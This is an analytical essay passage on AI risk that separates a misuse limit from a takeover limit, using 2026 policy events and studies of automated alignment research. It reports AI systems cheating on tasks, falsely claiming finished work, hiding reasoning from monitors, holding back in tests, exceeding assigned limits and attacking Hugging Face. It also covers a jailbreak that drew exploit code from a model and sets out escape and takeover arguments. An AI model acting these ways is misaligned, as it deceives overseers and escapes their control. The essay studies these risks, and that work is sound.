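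How soon models reach the takeover limit depends on how fast both capability and countermeasures improve, so faster research is far more dangerous when it speeds up AI models but not defences. Suppose the limits start 1,000× apart and better countermeasures raise the takeover limit fivefold every year (another invented figure). If effective compute grows 9× a year, models close the gap by a factor of only 1.8 a year and reach the limit in nearly 12 years. If effective compute grows 81× a year and defences still improve at the original rate, models reach it in about two and a half years. If defences also progress twice as fast, raising the limit 25× a year, models take almost six years.

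Pachocki is worried about this. He calls the need to build defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and says there is little time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. But he reports that one of OpenAI's main countermeasures, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which gives the models some incentive to hide things. The models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and at solving problems without writing anything down.

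The takeover limit may therefore fall as models improve, unless developers find other ways to monitor them. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal workings will help. He also expects the boundary between misuse and misaligned action to blur, because an agent that someone has trained to do harm may go well beyond what that person intended. It would then be much less useful to speak of a gap between the two limits, since one event could begin as misuse and end as an attempted takeover.

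### Evidence that would separate the three cases

Tracking models' weakest relevant abilities across several generations would help most in estimating the gap. It is probably wide if hacking and programming keep improving while strategic judgement and concealment stay poor, and narrower if all four improve together. The evidence so far is mixed. METR saw the clearest gains in Mythos 5.2 on tasks with checkable answers, which fits a wide gap. But Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring, which suggests that at least one kind of concealment is improving too.

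Companies could also publish how often people have to intervene in an agent's work. More than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks now require an intervention. If that share fell to 5% while agents also took over high-level planning, one of the better arguments for a wide gap would no longer hold. A rate that stayed near half while tasks got longer would be harder to interpret, because the agents would be improving but still depend on people.

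METR could repeat its study of research speed after a year. If AI systems were doing much more of Anthropic's work by then but progress was still only about twice the old rate, something other than research labour, perhaps computing power or the time experiments take, would be limiting it. If progress had reached four times the old rate, the two limits would be much more likely to lie close together in time, even if they were far apart in effective compute.

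Researchers could measure how much countermeasures matter by asking agents to keep a rogue deployment running in a closed network while a security team tries to remove it. They would test an older and a newer model against both older and newer defences. Suppose the older model lasts an hour against the old defences and the newer one lasts three days. If both last less than an hour against the new defences, defence matters more than the difference between models, and estimates of the gap should change whenever the defences do. If the newer model lasts three days against both sets of defences, the takeover limit is less responsive to countermeasures than Carlsmith hopes.

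Researchers should be more suspicious of poor results in such tests than of good ones. An agent that evades a competent security team for three days in a fair test has shown that it can, but one that gives up after an hour may be incapable, badly prompted or holding back. Evidence for a wide gap therefore needs additional checks for deliberate underperformance.

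## What each limit permits, and what goes wrong when they are confused

An AI system can exceed both limits, only one, or neither. Which limits it exceeds determines who can safely use it and which safeguards matter.

| Case | Example | Who could use it safely | Safeguards that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both limits | A small model that sorts customer emails | Almost anyone | Ordinary product testing, and rules against lesser harms such as spam |
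| Above the misuse limit only | Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic treats it | Vetted users, and the public if safeguards reliably block dangerous help | Refusals, classifiers, identity checks, security for the weights |
| Above the takeover limit only | A hypothetical system that runs a country's armed forces but knows nothing of use to criminals | Nobody, however trustworthy, without strong evidence that the system's aims are good | Alignment training, tests the system can't fool, monitoring, cutting its access |
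| Above both limits | A hypothetical system that can outwit governments and design new weapons | Only vetted users, and only with the same evidence about its aims | Both sets of safeguards |

No known system belongs in the bottom two rows. A system could enter the third row because of the power people give it. It could also do so if criminals could already get as much help from free models, because its uplift over that baseline would be zero.

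The two limits treat safeguards differently. Developers usually test for misuse with safeguards off, so a model past the misuse limit can still be acceptable with them on. The takeover limit already accounts for existing countermeasures, so when a system passes it, people can either improve those countermeasures until the system is below the limit again or trust its aims.

### What restricting users achieves

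Restricting who can use a model works well against misuse. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them would attempt a serious attack with it. That is 100 attackers. If the developer limits the model to 10,000 people, the expected number of attackers falls to 0.01, even if its vetting is no better than a lottery. (These numbers are invented, and they assume nobody steals the weights.)

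Suppose the same model has a 1% chance of attempting a takeover and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does, so the risk of a successful takeover is 1 in 1,000. Cutting off 99.99% of the customers may barely change that risk, because the developer can still be running thousands of copies on its own computers, with access to code, training data and perhaps the weights of the next model. Having fewer customers helps a little, since it means fewer copies and fewer connections to banks or power grids. But a system able to take over needs limits on what it can reach and do, regardless of who uses it.

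The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no outside users to restrict. OpenAI called the attack a warning that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### Safety research below each limit

A developer that wants AI to help with safety research has to know whether a model can be good enough at it without crossing either limit. Below the misuse limit, models can already do some useful work. Carlsmith lists several jobs AI systems were doing by 2025, including scoring other models' outputs during training, labelling parts of a neural network, and searching written reasoning for signs of cheating. Small models can do some of this, but people still have to decide what to look for and what the results mean.

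Models did much more of the research themselves in 2026. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a simplified version of the problem of how people could supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A weak model stood in for the human supervisor and trained a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

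The winning method worked less well on other tasks, closing 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. It gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. Some copies also cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer every time.

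A second study, in August, was closer to the work developers do before they release a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. It found improvements for all ten, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on. On deception, its methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers.

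That comparison favors Claude because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic adds that Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In the most relevant result for Carlsmith's range, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The tests covered only failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the study.

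These models were probably above the misuse limit and below the takeover limit. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was below the misuse limit, and Opus 4.6 and 4.8 are stronger successors to it. A ban on using any model above the misuse limit would therefore probably have prevented both studies. A rule restricting such models to vetted users would have allowed the studies, since the users were Anthropic's own researchers and fellows.

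### Would AI that can solve alignment also be able to rebel?

Carlsmith notes that some people expect AI labour to stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, also think this progress will require humans with enhanced abilities, which would take a long time and so would probably require a long global pause.

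According to one pessimistic argument, the range of capability in which AI can solve alignment but can't rebel is tiny or doesn't exist, and companies racing each other would not stop within it. Alignment researchers have to work out how an AI system settles conflicts between its goals and what it would do with more power. A system good enough to solve this problem could study itself, and would probably notice if its aims differed from its developer's. It would then have a reason to do bad work or to wait for a chance to escape. It might also have the means to rebel, since thousands of fast copies with better judgement than the best human scientists could be very hard to stop.

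Defenders of using AI for safety research reply that a system that knows it has bad aims can still produce useful research, as long as people can check its work and it has no good route to power. They think a weak system could help people align one slightly better than the best human researchers, which could then do more of the work, but they don't expect the weak system to solve the whole problem. Some defenders concede that a system trusted with all of the world's safety research could, almost by definition, seize power if it wanted to. They therefore expect systems below the takeover limit to give only partial help, though possibly a great deal of it.

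The two sides also mean different things by "alignment". For some pessimists, an aligned system has to share human values so fully that it would still act on them after long reflection and with unlimited power. Defenders usually have an easier goal in mind. They want a system that reliably does what people intend when they hand it research, including on tasks they can't easily check. A weak AI system could make good progress on the second kind of alignment and almost none on the first.

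They also disagree about whether partial progress adds up. If alignment is mostly many small problems, cheap AI labour should help a great deal. If it depends on one or two insights that nobody is close to, running experiments faster may use up the available time without producing them.

The 2026 studies are evidence that AI too weak to take over can help at least somewhat, but they are much weaker evidence that such help will be enough. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score for the April study, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

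### How honest research could still mislead

Automated research can also fail without the AI rebelling. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that AI systems doing research, even if they aren't secretly working against anyone, could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of the next model's safety, leading people to deploy a dangerous model.

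The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans judge badly, such as deciding what a test result implies about behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. Training rewards an AI system for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may also look nothing like human mistakes. An AI system doing research might, for example, give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.

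Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a severe problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if half of each study's 10% chance comes from a blind spot they all share, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 20. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so common blind spots are likely, and many AI-written studies together could be far weaker evidence than they seem.

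Current models give some grounds for this worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors today, but this may get harder as the work becomes more complex. Later results expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but in this one the result that exposes a mistake could be a catastrophe.

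A system below the takeover limit therefore can't seize power, but its research may still be unreliable. A system in the second row of the table could mislead people into building one in the fourth row.

### Which danger the US government cited in June 2026

The US government's action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the clearest case of officials restricting AI without fully explaining what they feared. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users'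 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The danger cited was misuse. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Lutnick's legal grounds also suggest a concern about misuse. The law firm Mayer Brown describes two in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. None of the published accounts of the letter mentions a fear that the models would act on their own.

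Lutnick was much less clear about which model capabilities justified the order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, reports that he gave no reason for the restrictions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter lacked details of the security concern. Both accounts are compatible with Reuters' report, because Lutnick identified the feared users but did not explain which ability they would exploit or how officials knew.

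Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

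If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers essentially no uplift over tools they already had. It could still have worried officials as a sign that someone would soon find a worse one, and Anthropic expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of abilities. But Lutnick doesn't appear to have made that separate argument in the letter.

The restrictions ended after measures were taken against misuse. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, following an evaluation of "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

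All of this makes sense for a model in the second row of the table, but very little of it would make sense for one in the third or fourth. The order, as reported, did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running the models inside the company. If officials had feared a takeover, their order would still have left the system running in one of the places where it could do the most harm.

### Orders and laws that leave the danger unnamed

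A vague order makes it hard to tell whether the remedy fits. On 18 June, members of Congress (2026) from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether free models that remained in public use had it too, and what would persuade the department to withdraw the order. A developer needs the same answers to know what to fix. Anthropic guessed correctly that a better classifier would help, but it had to work out the problem in almost daily talks with officials.

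Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter's contents were public, argued that private orders to single companies leave the public "in the dark" about the threat. It also noted speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, a company the administration was already in dispute with. That suspicion would have been easier to confirm or dismiss if officials had named a capability and applied the same test to every company.

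The department's later explanation added little. At a congressional hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). "Dissemination" again suggests a concern about misuse, since it refers to who gets the model. Kessler also said the department had tools to limit the spread of models if companies didn't follow the process in President Trump's June executive order.

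Under that process, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its public release. This is a sensible time to check for misuse, because most potential attackers don't have the model yet. But it may be too late to check for takeover capability, since the developer may already have used the model for months. The process could also miss models that a company never intends to release, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

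Secrecy is sometimes justified, because officials who describe a new way around a model's safeguards may help the people they want to stop. But they could say "we fear that foreign hackers will use this model" or "we fear that its developer can't control it" without revealing any technique.

### Passed tests and quiet years

People can mistake a good result on a misuse test for evidence that a model is safe in general. After the June dispute, government researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This was good evidence that the public would struggle to get dangerous help with hacking, but it was no evidence of what the underlying model might do on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond its assigned limits, was more informative about that.

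The government researchers made no claim about takeover. A reader who took their result as proof of safety from takeover would be assuming that the first two rows of the table were the only possibilities. The conclusion would probably be true for Mythos 5, because the model's other weaknesses kept it well short of the takeover limit. But the same reasoning would lead the reader to the same conclusion about a system in the third row, where it would be false.

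Anthropic activated its stricter protections for Opus 4 in May 2025, and no AI-assisted biological catastrophe followed. The opposite mistake is to conclude from this that warnings about takeover were exaggerated. Those warnings concern the third and fourth rows, and Opus 4 belonged at most in the second, so the outcome doesn't test them. Nor does it show that the concern about misuse was wrong, since Anthropic had said only that it could not rule the danger out, and had put safeguards in place to prevent it.

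A year without a successful attack is modest evidence against misuse uplift. In the earlier invented example, an AI system raised the yearly chance of at least one successful attack from 18% to 45%. A year without one is then 82% likely if there is no uplift and 55% likely if there is.

A year without disaster is far weaker evidence about takeover. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. Someone who gave Hubinger's view and no risk at all a 50% chance each should still give Hubinger's view 49.7% after a year without disaster. The change should be even smaller if most of the risk comes from later, more capable systems.

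Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone. A person can judge misuse to be the greater danger without making either mistake. That judgement would be a reason to put more effort into the second row, but not a reason to stop checking whether a system has reached the third.

### "Too dangerous to release"

A company may hold back a model because it fears how people would use it, though people often assume that it fears the model itself. Anthropic first shared Mythos with a small group of organisations in April 2026, warning that its ability to find security flaws made it too risky to distribute more widely, according to Fortune (2026). That warning was about misuse, so it belongs in the second row. A model that is too dangerous for the public can still be very useful to people who defend hospitals and banks, which is why Anthropic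 gave Mythos to some of them.

Public reaction to OpenAI's Astra made the two dangers even harder to tell apart. In September, TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* presented the model as arriving just as people begin to ask whether humans or AI are in charge. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that caution was warranted and that no one fully understood the consequences of such capable AI. His words were broad enough that they could be read as a warning about AI taking charge, but OpenAI's most serious finding about Astra was its Critical rating for cybersecurity. The company had not found that Astra could take control of anything against humanity's resistance.

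The columnist's unease had some basis, since OpenAI was also guarding against unauthorised actions by Astra itself. But it would be a mistake to treat the restriction as evidence that Astra belonged in the fourth row. If the public takes every restricted release as a takeover warning, and the models later reach millions of people without incident, people will be less likely to believe a real warning.

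### Safeguards aimed at the wrong danger

A safeguard against misuse can work as designed and still miss dangers that don't come from users. After the June dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale is sensible for misuse, but it doesn't apply when a model evades its monitors without any prompting from a user, because there is no jailbreak.

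The reverse error is to rely on alignment or confinement to prevent misuse. An obedient, well-confined model can still answer a terrorist's questions, so a developer could implement the third row's safeguards very well and still have a model unfit for public release.

Safeguards against misuse can weaken defences against takeover. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift its June restrictions, which had taken the models away from defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Some of that coding and debugging would presumably have made software more secure, and secure software is one of the main obstacles to an AI system trying to spread. If any of the foreign employees shut out by the order were checking the models for misalignment, the order interrupted that work too.

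These drawbacks may well be acceptable when a jailbreak gives attackers a large advantage, but they are hard to justify when, as Anthropic's tests suggested, older models provide the same help.

### When one heading for both dangers makes sense

Some people prefer to treat "dangerous AI" as one problem, and for some purposes they are right, most clearly with AI agents that can hack. In August, before OpenAI had settled on Astra's rating, it isolated its test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted the model's weights, and began watching for signs of misalignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes these measures as a single package. Most of them protect against both misuse and takeover. Encrypted weights are harder for a spy to steal and harder for the model to copy out, and an isolated test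 environment limits the damage whether the agent is following a criminal's orders or its own plan.

A single heading for misuse and misalignment also suits emergencies and incident reports. If agents are breaking into hospitals, responders should be able to shut them down without first establishing whether a person sent them. A company often won't know at first whether an incident is misuse or misalignment, and it could use a rule that covered only one as an excuse not to report the other.

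A single law with the power to halt dangerous models also has a political advantage. Legislators have limited time, and one law could win support both from people who worry about AI takeover and from the many who doubt it could ever happen but still want protection from hackers and weapons. Even while objecting to the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

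A single heading for both dangers is too broad for deciding who may use a model or what would make it safe to switch back on. For a model that helps attackers, a regulator can ask for a list of vetted users and a test of the classifiers, which is roughly how the June restrictions ended. For a system that might take over, the regulator would need evidence about its aims, the company's internal monitors, and how long people would take to shut down every copy. A law could put both dangers under one regulator and still require the regulator to state in every order which danger it addresses.
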